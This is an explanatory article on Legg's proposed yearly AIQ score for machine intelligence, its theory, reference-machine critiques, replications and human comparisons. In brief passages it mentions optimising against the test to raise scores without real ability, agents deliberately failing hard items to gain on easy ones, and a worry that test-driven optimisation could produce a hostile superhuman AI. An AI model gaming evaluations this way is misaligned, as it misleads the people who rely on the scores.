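# Tracking AI progress with a fixed intelligence test and estimating when machines pass human level

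## The proposal for a yearly machine intelligence score

A yearly machine intelligence score is a proposed way of tracking progress in artificial intelligence. Each year, someone gives the best available program the same test and plots the result. Some people also take the test, and their scores are plotted to show human level. If the machine scores rise in a regular trend, extending it gives an estimate of when machines will reach that level. The proposal dates to an August 2010 talk by the AI researcher Shane Legg and a blog post published within days of it. What the chart could show about progress is a separate question from whether the date machines reach human level on it would have much to do with when AI changes the world.

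### Legg's talk and the missing chart

Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010) gives the venue as the Hyatt Regency, and *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk as "Universal measures of intelligence". Legg was then a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute at University College London, and soon afterwards co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

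In the talk, Legg showed a chart of the speed of the fastest supercomputers by year, and wanted the same chart for machine intelligence. The technology site SmartData Collective reported the next day that Legg had said the most powerful machines would do $10^{20}$ calculations a second within 15 years if exponential growth continued.

The hardware chart used a standard measure. Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a blog post from the previous December, described one version of the chart, which plotted estimated LINPACK scores over 50 years. LINPACK times a computer on solving systems of linear equations, so machines from different decades can be compared on the same kind of work, though Legg still had to compensate for changes in measurement. The post argued that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle to human-level AI any longer, and that the main question was whether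 researchers could find the right algorithms. There was no similar chart for algorithms. The SmartData Collective account asserted that software was advancing much more slowly than hardware, which may well have been true, but there was no measurement of software progress to check this against.

Legg's candidate for the score was the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, which averages a program's reward over many randomly generated environments. The test uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The following year, Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness published the test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the field would lack reliable ways to measure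 its progress.

### McCluskey's suggestion

Peter McCluskey, who was in the audience, wrote about the talk on the blog Bayesian Investor on 17 August and called it the most interesting of the Summit. He reported that Legg had done much of the work on the test in the week before the talk and said that specifying the set of environments would take a 50-page paper. Legg gave two reasons for some confidence in the set: different subsets produced roughly similar results, and a person who tried a small subset found some environments easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand.

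McCluskey thought that with a few more months of work Legg could calculate the AIQ of the best program in each year, along with the AIQ of some smart humans. These scores would give some idea of whether AI researchers had been making steady progress and, if so, when the trend was likely to cross the human level. McCluskey wrote that an educated guess about when AI would have a major impact on the world "should help a bit in preparing for it."

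That claim is modest, but it depends on extrapolating from steady past progress, using the forecast to date human-level scores, and using that date to estimate when AI will have an impact. McCluskey also had doubts about the environments, because they weren't described fully enough to show whether they resembled what an AI would meet in the real world or merely suited the program Legg had tested on them.

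McCluskey also worried that someone might misuse the test as the target for genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by keeping and varying the highest scorers. Given enough computing power, McCluskey thought, this would probably produce a superhuman intelligence hostile to human interests, though the computing power of 2010 was not enough. Optimisation could also make the chart unreliable without producing such an intelligence. A test that takes few resources to run is easy to optimise against, and developers who do so can raise the score without raising whatever it was meant to track.

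### Why a fixed test scored by machine appeals

The best-known alternative in 2010 was the Turing test, in which human judges converse by text with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a computer. In *Universal Intelligence*, the theoretical work behind AIQ, Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out that the result depends on the judges. Some judges had classed plainly unintelligent programs as human, and at least one person had failed because a judge believed no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The test is also pass or fail, so when every program is far from passing, it cannot show whether this year's programs are closer than last year's. Legg and Veness noted that a continuous score avoids this problem.

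Automatic scoring also matters because Legg and Hutter wanted to test the ability to learn, not only what a subject already knows. Psychologists test this in people by setting a problem, giving feedback and watching how the subject adapts, but such tests are expensive and open to the tester's bias. When the subject is a machine, a program can do the tester's job. Anyone with a working copy of a program from 2010 can then test it alongside one from 2026, under the same rules and without reassembling a panel of judges. Legg and Veness made their code public, which such reruns require.

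Agreeing in advance on a target score, on a test that nobody may alter, also makes it harder to move the goalposts. Legg and Hutter observed that people stopped treating memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence when computers made both trivial; chess, a demanding game for people, turned out to be solvable largely by brute-force search. In the 2009 post, Legg expected sceptics to deny that human-level AI had arrived even when it had.

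A fixed test, though, locks in any mistakes made in its design. Some changes to the standard for machine intelligence are corrections. When a chess program wins by searching millions of positions and can do nothing else, it's reasonable to conclude that chess was a worse measure of general ability than people had supposed.

### The systems that now take the tests

Legg designed AIQ for agents that learn while they are being tested. Most of the programs on today's charts are language models, which work differently. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it, so it can write answers, essays or computer code one piece at a time. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The average error that remains is called the pretraining loss.

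Developers then train the model further. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that are verified as correct. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. This approach has become standard, and Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes all major general-purpose models as reasoning models. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models at a given time.

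The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains on mathematics, software and science from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. The same model can therefore earn different scores depending on how much computing power it is allowed. A yearly chart needs to fix that amount for "the best program's score" to have a definite value.

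### What the chart needs

Using yearly scores to estimate when AI will have an impact requires a fixed test, a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, a human score on that scale, enough yearly scores to fit a trend, and a link between the scores and effects in the world.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A fixed benchmark keeps its tasks, scoring and conditions the same from year to year, including the time and computing power allowed. Even then, a model's training data may contain test questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it can turn a test of ability into a test of recall.

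A benchmark can also run out of room. Saturation is the state in which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number by comparing the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the noise one would expect in that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

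Here $m$ is the square root of the number of questions, and $S$ runs from 0, when the leading models are easy to separate, to 1, when they are not. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the best model gets 95% right, $S$ is about 0.003 if the fifth-best model gets 85% and about 0.91 if it gets 94%. A score of 0.91 falls in the highest of five bands.

Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, more often in the older ones. The exact count depends on their use of the square root of the number of questions, which they chose to keep very large tests from dominating. Under ordinary sampling theory, a one-point gap on 10,000 questions is about three standard errors, enough to separate two models. When they used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same band. They also found that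 keeping test questions private did little to prevent saturation, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

Whether progress looks steady depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a program's accuracy over four years is 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. Its gains in percentage points are shrinking fast, but it is halving its errors every year, which is a steady rate. If people score 97%, the program would reach their level in about six months at the last year's pace in percentage points, or in a little over a year if it kept halving its errors. A forecast therefore needs a reason for using one scale over the other.

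Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of machine intelligence, rather than a relative one like IQ. An IQ score compares a person with a group whose average is set at 100. They rejected this approach for machines because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because the group itself changes as technology advances.

The present equivalent of McCluskey's "some smart humans" is a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people gets on a benchmark under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks developers who use a human baseline to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any differences from the test the AI took.

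The choice of group feeds straight into the result. Call the human baseline $h$ and let the fitted trend of machine scores be $a + bt$, with $t$ in years. The crossing date, at which the trend reaches the baseline, is

$$t^* = \frac{h - a}{b}.$$

Raising the baseline by 20 points, say by testing specialists instead of students, delays the crossing by $20/b$ years, which is four years if machines gain 5 points a year and ten if they gain 2. The benchmark can remain useful after the crossing. Akhtar and colleagues stress that models can match people and still differ measurably from one another, provided the test has harder questions left.

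Estimating a future $t^*$ requires extrapolation, which means extending a curve beyond its data, and a yearly chart gains data slowly. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two scores can't show whether a straight line is the right shape. A chart that began in 2010 with one score a year would have 17 points at the end of 2026. Testing old programs retrospectively or scoring several systems each year could add more, but several scores from the same year provide little information about how fast the best score changes between years.

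The remaining step, from score to impact, is what makes McCluskey's date useful. AI with the kind of impact in question is often called transformative AI, a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

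The definition concerns a system's effects and sets no level of ability it must reach, whereas a benchmark score measures only how well the system performs a set of tasks. Large effects could come before machines reach the human score if a program that is worse than people overall is far better at something valuable. They could also come long afterward if the test omits abilities the work requires. McCluskey's chart therefore needs evidence of a fairly regular interval between the date machines reach the human score and the date large effects appear. A gap at any one of the five points would make the forecast unreliable, so each point has to be checked against the evidence gathered since 2010.

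## The AIQ test in theory and in runs on artificial agents

AIQ approximates universal intelligence, a quantity that nobody can calculate. Legg and Hutter derived its formula from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Most of the dispute about AIQ is about how the formula weights those environments.

### Universal intelligence

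Legg and Hutter give a game with two coins as one example of an environment. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2), sees the coins land, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing 2 is right 81% of the time, so an agent that notices the bias and switches to 2 will earn more than one that keeps guessing 1.

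Universal intelligence adds up an agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, represented by its rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.

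$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long record of coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the definition needs a fixed language, called the reference machine.

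The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit in $K(\mu)$. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter let the simple ones count most because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next one. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler, and extra weight on simple environments favours agents that reason in the same way.

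The measure gives low scores to agents with narrow skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do extremely well in the chess environment, but that environment carries little weight because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would outscore it. AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Hutter, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

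Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ because it depends on $K$, which nobody can compute. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter candidate, but some candidates run forever, and no general method can identify which. Even if we knew $K$, the sum would have infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition, not a test. They also left out the computing power an agent uses because they considered efficiency separate from intelligence. A chart of $\Upsilon$ by year would therefore combine gains from better algorithms with gains from bigger computers.

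### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent A earns 1 in environment E1 and 0 in environment E2, while agent B earns 0 in E1 and 1 in E2. On a reference machine where the shortest program for E1 takes 2 bits and the shortest for E2 takes 5, A scores $2^{-2} = 1/4$ and B scores $2^{-5} = 1/32$. On a second machine that swaps the two lengths, B scores 1/4 and A scores 1/32. If A is the best AI program of some year and B is a person, the AI program is well past human level on the first machine and far below it on the second.

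Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of the translator. This result, the invariance theorem, makes Kolmogorov complexity useful for many purposes. The bound is much weaker for a weighted sum. A difference of 3 bits was enough to change the scores above by a factor of 8, and a translator of 100 bits would allow a factor of about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter warned that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

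Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how large the effect can get without that restriction. For any environment one cares to pick, there is a reference machine on which an agent's score is half its reward in that environment, plus an amount as small as one likes for everything else. The construction takes a few lines:

- The one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment.
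- After $n+1$ leading zeros, the machine behaves like an ordinary one and runs whatever comes next.
- A program with between 1 and $n$ leading zeros never halts.

With $n = 10$, all the other environments have a combined weight below 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum possible on that machine.

In a longer version of the paper, Hibbard (2008) applied this to AIXI. One can write an environment that contains a table of AIXI's first $n$ moves, gives no reward for those moves, and gives some other agent full reward. A reference machine that gives this environment half the weight can then rank the other agent above AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible. This doesn't contradict the theorem that AIXI is optimal, because the theorem assumes that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

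Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores within any chosen margin of the maximum. They also proved that some reference machine gives AIXI a score near 0 while the best agents score near 1. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 forever after one particular first action and 0 forever after any other. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

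The choice of machine does much more harm here than in the theory of prediction, where changing it alters the total number of wrong predictions only by a constant. This is because an agent has to explore to learn what its actions do. A program that predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can correct its mistakes. But an agent that starts out expecting disaster from some action will never try it, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

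One could rule out rigged machines by requiring a "natural" one. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define satisfactorily. They discuss an attempt to derive a stable ranking of machines from how easily they simulate one another, but no such ranking exists. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine would limit the bias, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

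Giving all environments equal weight doesn't work either. Hibbard considered environments with a finite number of internal states, none of which ever recurs, and weighted all those of the same size equally. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because the past carries no information about the future, leaving agents nothing to learn.

Simplicity is a debatable thing to favour, too. Hibbard pointed out that Occam's razor is a rule about answers, whereas the programs in this measure act as questions, and one could argue that harder questions deserve more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* makes a related complaint that applies whichever machine one picks. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, yet performance on those at or below 100 almost completely determines the score.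 (Something like this is unavoidable in any sum with finite total weight over infinitely many environments.)

Legg and Veness replied to Hibbard when they published AIQ. They accepted that problematic reference machines exist and called the measure's dependence on the choice of machine perhaps its most worrying potential problem. But they believed that a fairly simple and natural machine would give sensible results, and they built one to test this. They also argued that a very powerful agent would score well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test. Practice does make the rigged examples less of a problem, since an agent that has seen a few samples will know which first move to avoid. But it also lets developers tailor an agent to one machine's quirks, which would make a yearly chart of scores misleading.

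The proofs show that some reference machines give absurd rankings, but not that two reasonable ones would disagree about any pair of real programs. Only trials can settle that. Fixing one reference machine would make scores from different years comparable, but the human level on the test is more sensitive to which machine is chosen. Legg and Veness noted that a somewhat more complex machine might have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, and people would presumably do much better on that than on a machine whose short programs manipulate abstract symbols. The choice of machine could therefore move the date when programs pass human level by many years without changing the order of any two programs.

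### How the test works

AIQ gets around the uncomputable $K$ by sampling. If one writes a program by flipping coins, a program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs turn up more often in just the proportions that the weighting calls for. A plain average over randomly drawn programs then does the work of the weighted sum:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

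where $p_1, \dots, p_N$ are the sampled programs and $\hat V^\pi_{p_i}$ is the reward that the agent actually collected in one trial with program $p_i$.

This differs slightly from the original measure because an environment's weight now comes from all the programs that produce it, though the shortest counts most. The test therefore doesn't require finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness mention an older test that did try to find it, and calculating the complexity of a 15-symbol program for that test meant running more than 2 trillion programs.

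As the reference machine they chose BF, a language by Urban Müller with only eight symbols. Two of them move a pointer along a tape of cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two mark the start and end of a loop, one reads an input and one writes an output. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random value, so that environments can involve chance. Every string of BF symbols is a valid program, which makes random sampling easy. (In most languages a random string is just a syntax error.)

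One trial goes like this:

1. Draw random symbols until the end-of-program symbol appears. Strip out pointless code, such as a step right followed at once by a step left, and throw away programs that lack instructions for reading the agent's actions or writing output.
2. Put the agent's latest action on the input tape, along with a history of its earlier ones, and run the program.
3. Take the first output symbol as the reward, rescaled to run from −100 to +100, and the next one as the observation.
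4. If the program takes more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle, discard it. About 90% of programs stay within the limit and produce output.
5. Pass the reward and observation to the agent, get its next action and repeat for a fixed number of cycles.

The 1,000-step limit is a practical way to handle programs that never halt, but it also discards programs that would have halted eventually. Faster computers could allow a higher limit, which would bring the estimate closer to the ideal.

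In BF, a comma reads a symbol and a full stop writes one, so the program `,..` reads an input and writes it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. If there are five symbols, 0 to 4, and the input is the agent's latest action, action 0 earns −100 and action 4 earns +100. A competent agent will soon learn to choose 4.

The first bit of each program determines whether to flip the sign of all its rewards. With the bit on, the same agent has to discover that 0 is now the best action. The bit sets the zero point of the scale at random behavior, because an agent that acts at random behaves the same way whether or not the rewards are flipped, so its gains and losses cancel and its expected score is zero. A program that gives a reward of +100 whatever the agent does gives −100 in its flipped form, so it adds nothing to any agent's score. A perfect agent would therefore score below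 100, and how far below is an open question. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, a set of slides on the test (Vadinský, 2016), lists the gap between the theoretical and the practically achievable maximum among the issues in interpreting AIQ scores.

Every cycle in a trial counts equally. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, but that would all but ignore the cycles in which the agent has learned most. Equal weighting makes the length of the trial important. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. The explorer looks much worse after 100 cycles, with an average of 0.36, but is ahead after 1,000, with an average of about 0.94.

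### Getting a precise score from random programs

Random sampling converges slowly because halving the error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness ran trials in parallel and used several other methods to speed it up.

Stratified sampling gave roughly a fourfold improvement. It divides programs into groups, here by length and by whether they contain certain patterns of symbols, and samples most heavily from groups that are common and have widely varying scores. The best allocation gives each group trials in proportion to its share of all programs times the standard deviation of its scores. If 80% of programs have a standard deviation of 10 and the other 20% have one of 80, the products are 8 and 16, so the smaller group should get two-thirds of the trials. The final score still weights each group's average by its true share of programs, so the estimate stays unbiased. In practice,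 the method sampled fewer trivial programs. When Legg and Veness tested one of their agents, programs of ten symbols or fewer fell from almost 40% of the sample to 20%.

The AIQ test compares two agents by running both on the same programs, so neither can score higher by drawing an easier sample. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. If the agents' scores on individual programs have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is $0.2\sigma^2$ per program, down from $2\sigma^2$ with independent samples.

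They also ran each program twice, once with the sign bit off and once with it on, and averaged the results, because luck in one run tends to offset luck in the other. The gain was usually less than a factor of 1.5.

A yearly chart would compare years such as 2010 and 2026 most precisely if it used the same programs every time, but developers could then train on those programs. Drawing a new sample each year makes memorising the programs useless but adds noise. The ability to draw new samples is an advantage of AIQ over a fixed list of questions, because the supply of programs never runs out and they all come from the same distribution. However, new samples don't protect against an agent that has trained on a million other BF programs.

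### The first results

In the 2010 talk, Legg showed five AIQ scores: 0, 277, 303, 405 and 477. According to McCluskey's post on Bayesian Investor, the version in the talk used more than a thousand environments. The scores can't be on the same scale as those from the published test, which are averages per cycle with rewards of at most 100, so a chart started that August would have needed recalculating within about a year.

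The published runs covered six agents:

- Random picks actions at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action, ignores observations, and picks the best action apart from a fixed fraction of random tries.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions that led up to a reward.
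- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, from Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, is a practical approximation of AIXI. It learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures before each action.

Legg and Veness ran 10,000 samples per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow, and searched for the best settings for each agent. With five symbols and trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order of the list, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, as expected with less time to learn. The others kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn, and attempts to modify the agent to do as well in short trials failed. Which program scores best on AIQ therefore depends on the length of the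 trial, so a yearly chart would need to use the same length every year.

Legg and Veness then varied the reference machine slightly, using 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, adding observation cells, swapping the order of reward and observation, and raising the computing limit. Larger sets of actions and observations slowed learning for all the agents, but the results were otherwise qualitatively the same. These machines are all versions of BF, so the results are little evidence of what would happen on a machine modelled on an ordinary programming language with numbers, as Hibbard had recommended. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had provided only one data point, but took some comfort from BF being the first machine they had tried.

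Legg and Veness varied two settings that affect how powerful MC-AIXI is to see whether its AIQ score would change. Running more simulations before each action raised the score consistently. Modeling longer stretches of history helped only up to a depth of 8, after which the score appeared to level off. However, the error bars were too wide to be sure, and the 50,000-cycle trials may have been too short for deeper models to improve the score.

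The ranking gives the test some support, since it's what an expert in reinforcement learning would have predicted, and a test that put Freq above Q(λ) would be hard to take seriously. But all five learning agents are reinforcement learners of the sort the test assumes, and MC-AIXI approximates the agent that maximises the underlying measure. McCluskey had worried in 2010 that the environments might suit MC-AIXI. The published description explains where the environments come from, and they weren't chosen by searching for programs that MC-AIXI handles well. However, these runs don't show whether a high AIQ goes with competence at anything outside BF.

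### Replication and newer learning algorithms

Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher in Prague, reran the experiments with newly sampled programs. Vadinský's 2016 slides give the preliminary differences from the original scores under the default settings. Positive numbers mean the replication scored higher.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
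| Q(0) | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.3 |

The confidence intervals are about ±0.6 or ±0.7 for the four simpler agents and just under ±2 for MC-AIXI. The results agree well for a test built from random programs, and the order of the agents by their best score stayed the same. The Q-learning agents scored about a point lower in the longer trials, which is slightly more than chance would explain. On a yearly chart, a one-point rise between two laboratories' measurements would mean very little.

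The gaps for MC-AIXI were larger because the original settings weren't known. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the worst group averaged 26.8 and the best averaged 51.9. Much of the difference came from how far ahead the agent planned. Settings that had it plan only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and the rest averaged 49.5. This is a problem for McCluskey's idea of scoring the best program of each year. An old program that nobody has tuned properly could score half of what it's capable of, and a chart comparing it with a carefully tuned new one would overstate progress.

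The full paper, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), reports the same pattern. Results for the four simpler agents matched the original ones well, but those for MC-AIXI didn't. Changing the number of available actions made a qualitative difference, contrary to what Legg and Veness had found, while changing the number of observation cells did not. In the 2016 slides, scores fell as the number of actions grew for every agent except Freq, MC-AIXI's fell most, and the order of the agents changed. The slides suggest that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol version of the test. If so, retuning each agent might restore the original order. Even so, a small change to the test can rearrange the ranking if the agents aren't retuned.

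Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but limited as a general method of evaluation. It depends on the reference machine, is sensitive to its settings, and needs a lot of computing to search through each agent's options. The differences between agents were also small, which suggests the environments may not be complex enough. Some environments can't separate good agents from bad ones. The 2016 slides list programs whose rewards depend purely on chance, programs that give the agent no observation, and programs that replace the agent's action with a random symbol.

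Later tests with neural networks support the same conclusion. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024; presented in 2023) compared Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). VPG and PPO train a neural network to choose actions directly and learn only from actions taken under their current policy, whereas Q-learning can also use other experience. With short training, the differences were large. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. With enough training, all three reached a comparable maximum AIQ.

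This result is a problem for the yearly chart. Q-learning dates from 1989 and PPO from 2017, and a chart of the highest AIQ that each method can reach would be almost flat across those 28 years. Over the same period, reinforcement learning went from toy problems to playing Atari games from the raw screen image and beating the best human Go players. Environments with five symbols are probably too simple for a neural network to do better than a table. Another possibility is that the newer methods aren't more intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense and only cope better with large inputs. Vadinský and Zeman took the results as a sign that the test is useful, and it may well be useful for comparing how fast agents learn. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the programme to deep Q-learning, which replaces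 the table in Q-learning with a neural network.

McCluskey suggested a yearly series of AIQ scores sixteen years ago, but none appears to exist, and no one appears to have published an AIQ for a language model. (Pereyda (2025) uses "Artificial Intelligence Quotient" for something else, a framework for measuring how complex and how similar a benchmark's domains are.) One plausible reason is the amount of computation required. A run of 10,000 programs at 100,000 cycles each requires a billion actions, which is easy for an agent that looks up a number in a table but takes a huge amount of computation for a model that has to process a long text before each move. Shorter trials would need less computation, but they would measure how quickly a model learns, and the MC-AIXI runs showed that this can give a different ranking.

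### Tests that get harder as the subject improves

AIQ can saturate even though it can generate environments of any complexity, because the average gives most of its weight to short programs. Legg and Veness looked through a variety of the environments and found those with fewer than 5 symbols uninteresting, while many of those with 30 seemed incomprehensible. An agent that mastered everything up to moderate length would score close to the maximum, and further gains on hard environments would barely raise its score. Other designs from the same theory address this by controlling difficulty directly.

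The C-test, by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, dates from 1998 and looks much like part of an ordinary IQ test. The subject continues a sequence of letters or fills in a missing one. Among the items Legg and Hutter reproduce, "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with m. Another, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves one sequence that goes forwards two letters at a time with another that goes backwards. The C-test measures complexity with Levin's $Kt$ instead of Kolmogorov complexity. $Kt$ counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable, since a program that runs for too long can no longer be the simplest.

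The C-test also reduces the reference machine problem. It uses only items for which one explanation is much simpler than any rival, so a modest change of machine is unlikely to change the correct answer. Legg and Hutter's main objection is that the subject only observes the sequence and can't affect it, so the test leaves out exploration and planning. In this respect, the C-test is closer to text prediction than to AIQ.

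In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe proposed an interactive test called the anytime intelligence test. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) explain in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* that the name refers to being able to stop the test at any point, though the score becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The test starts with simple environments and moves to harder ones as the subject succeeds. According to *AIXI-style IQ tests*, a forum post about the project, the design excludes random environments and those in which the agent can "die", and has rules against gaming the test. Without such rules, a subject could fail hard items on purpose and then get perfect scores on easy ones.

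Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also require that the agent can always influence its rewards and that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of zero. AIQ adopted the second condition but not the first, so it wastes trials on programs where the agent's actions don't affect its rewards. An adaptive test would suit a chart that has to run for decades, because an agent from 2010 and one from 2026 would each spend most of their time on environments near the limit of their ability. But the two agents would take largely different tests, so comparing them would depend on the complexity scale being right, and that scale again depends on a reference machine.

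The theory drew new attention in 2026 as a way to describe machines beyond human level, where a test must have no ceiling. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat machine intelligence as a continuum with Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at its far end. They describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, so an individual's benchmark score would be little help in placing it on the continuum. To extrapolate from existing systems, though, they point to benchmark stitching, a statistical method that puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale.

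## Finding the human level by testing people

No human AIQ score appears to exist, so McCluskey's chart still has no line for human level. The one person known to have tried the test, in 2010, took a small part of it and found some of the environments incomprehensible. According to Bayesian Investor, Legg implied that a person would need a long time to finish the whole test. The version published in 2011 would take even longer. A full run requires a billion actions, and at four seconds an action a person would need about 127 years without a break. Even 1,000 programs of 1,000 cycles each would take 46 days. A test for people has to be far shorter, but shortening it can change which agent scores highest, as it did with MC-AIXI.

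### People and Q-learning on the same test

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gave the same test to people and to Q-learning, the table-based learning algorithm from 1989. The people were 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. The test takes about 20 minutes and is a simplified version of the anytime intelligence test that does not adjust its difficulty to the subject.

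Each environment is a small network of cells. Two characters called Good and Evil move around it, both repeating the same fixed sequence of moves from random starting cells. Good leaves positive rewards of up to 1 in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative rewards down to −1. The subject also moves from cell to cell and collects the rewards it finds. It can see the whole network, but it has to work out which character is Good and where Good will go next. Moving at random earns zero on average.

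The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with no skull or similar image to identify Evil. They played seven environments of 3 to 9 cells, with 20 to 80 moves in each and 350 in total.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference is not significant (P = 0.51), and neither side was significantly better at any network size. But a sample of 20 people is too small to show that the two were equal. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for the people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. They rule out the large human lead that we would expect from a good test of intelligence.

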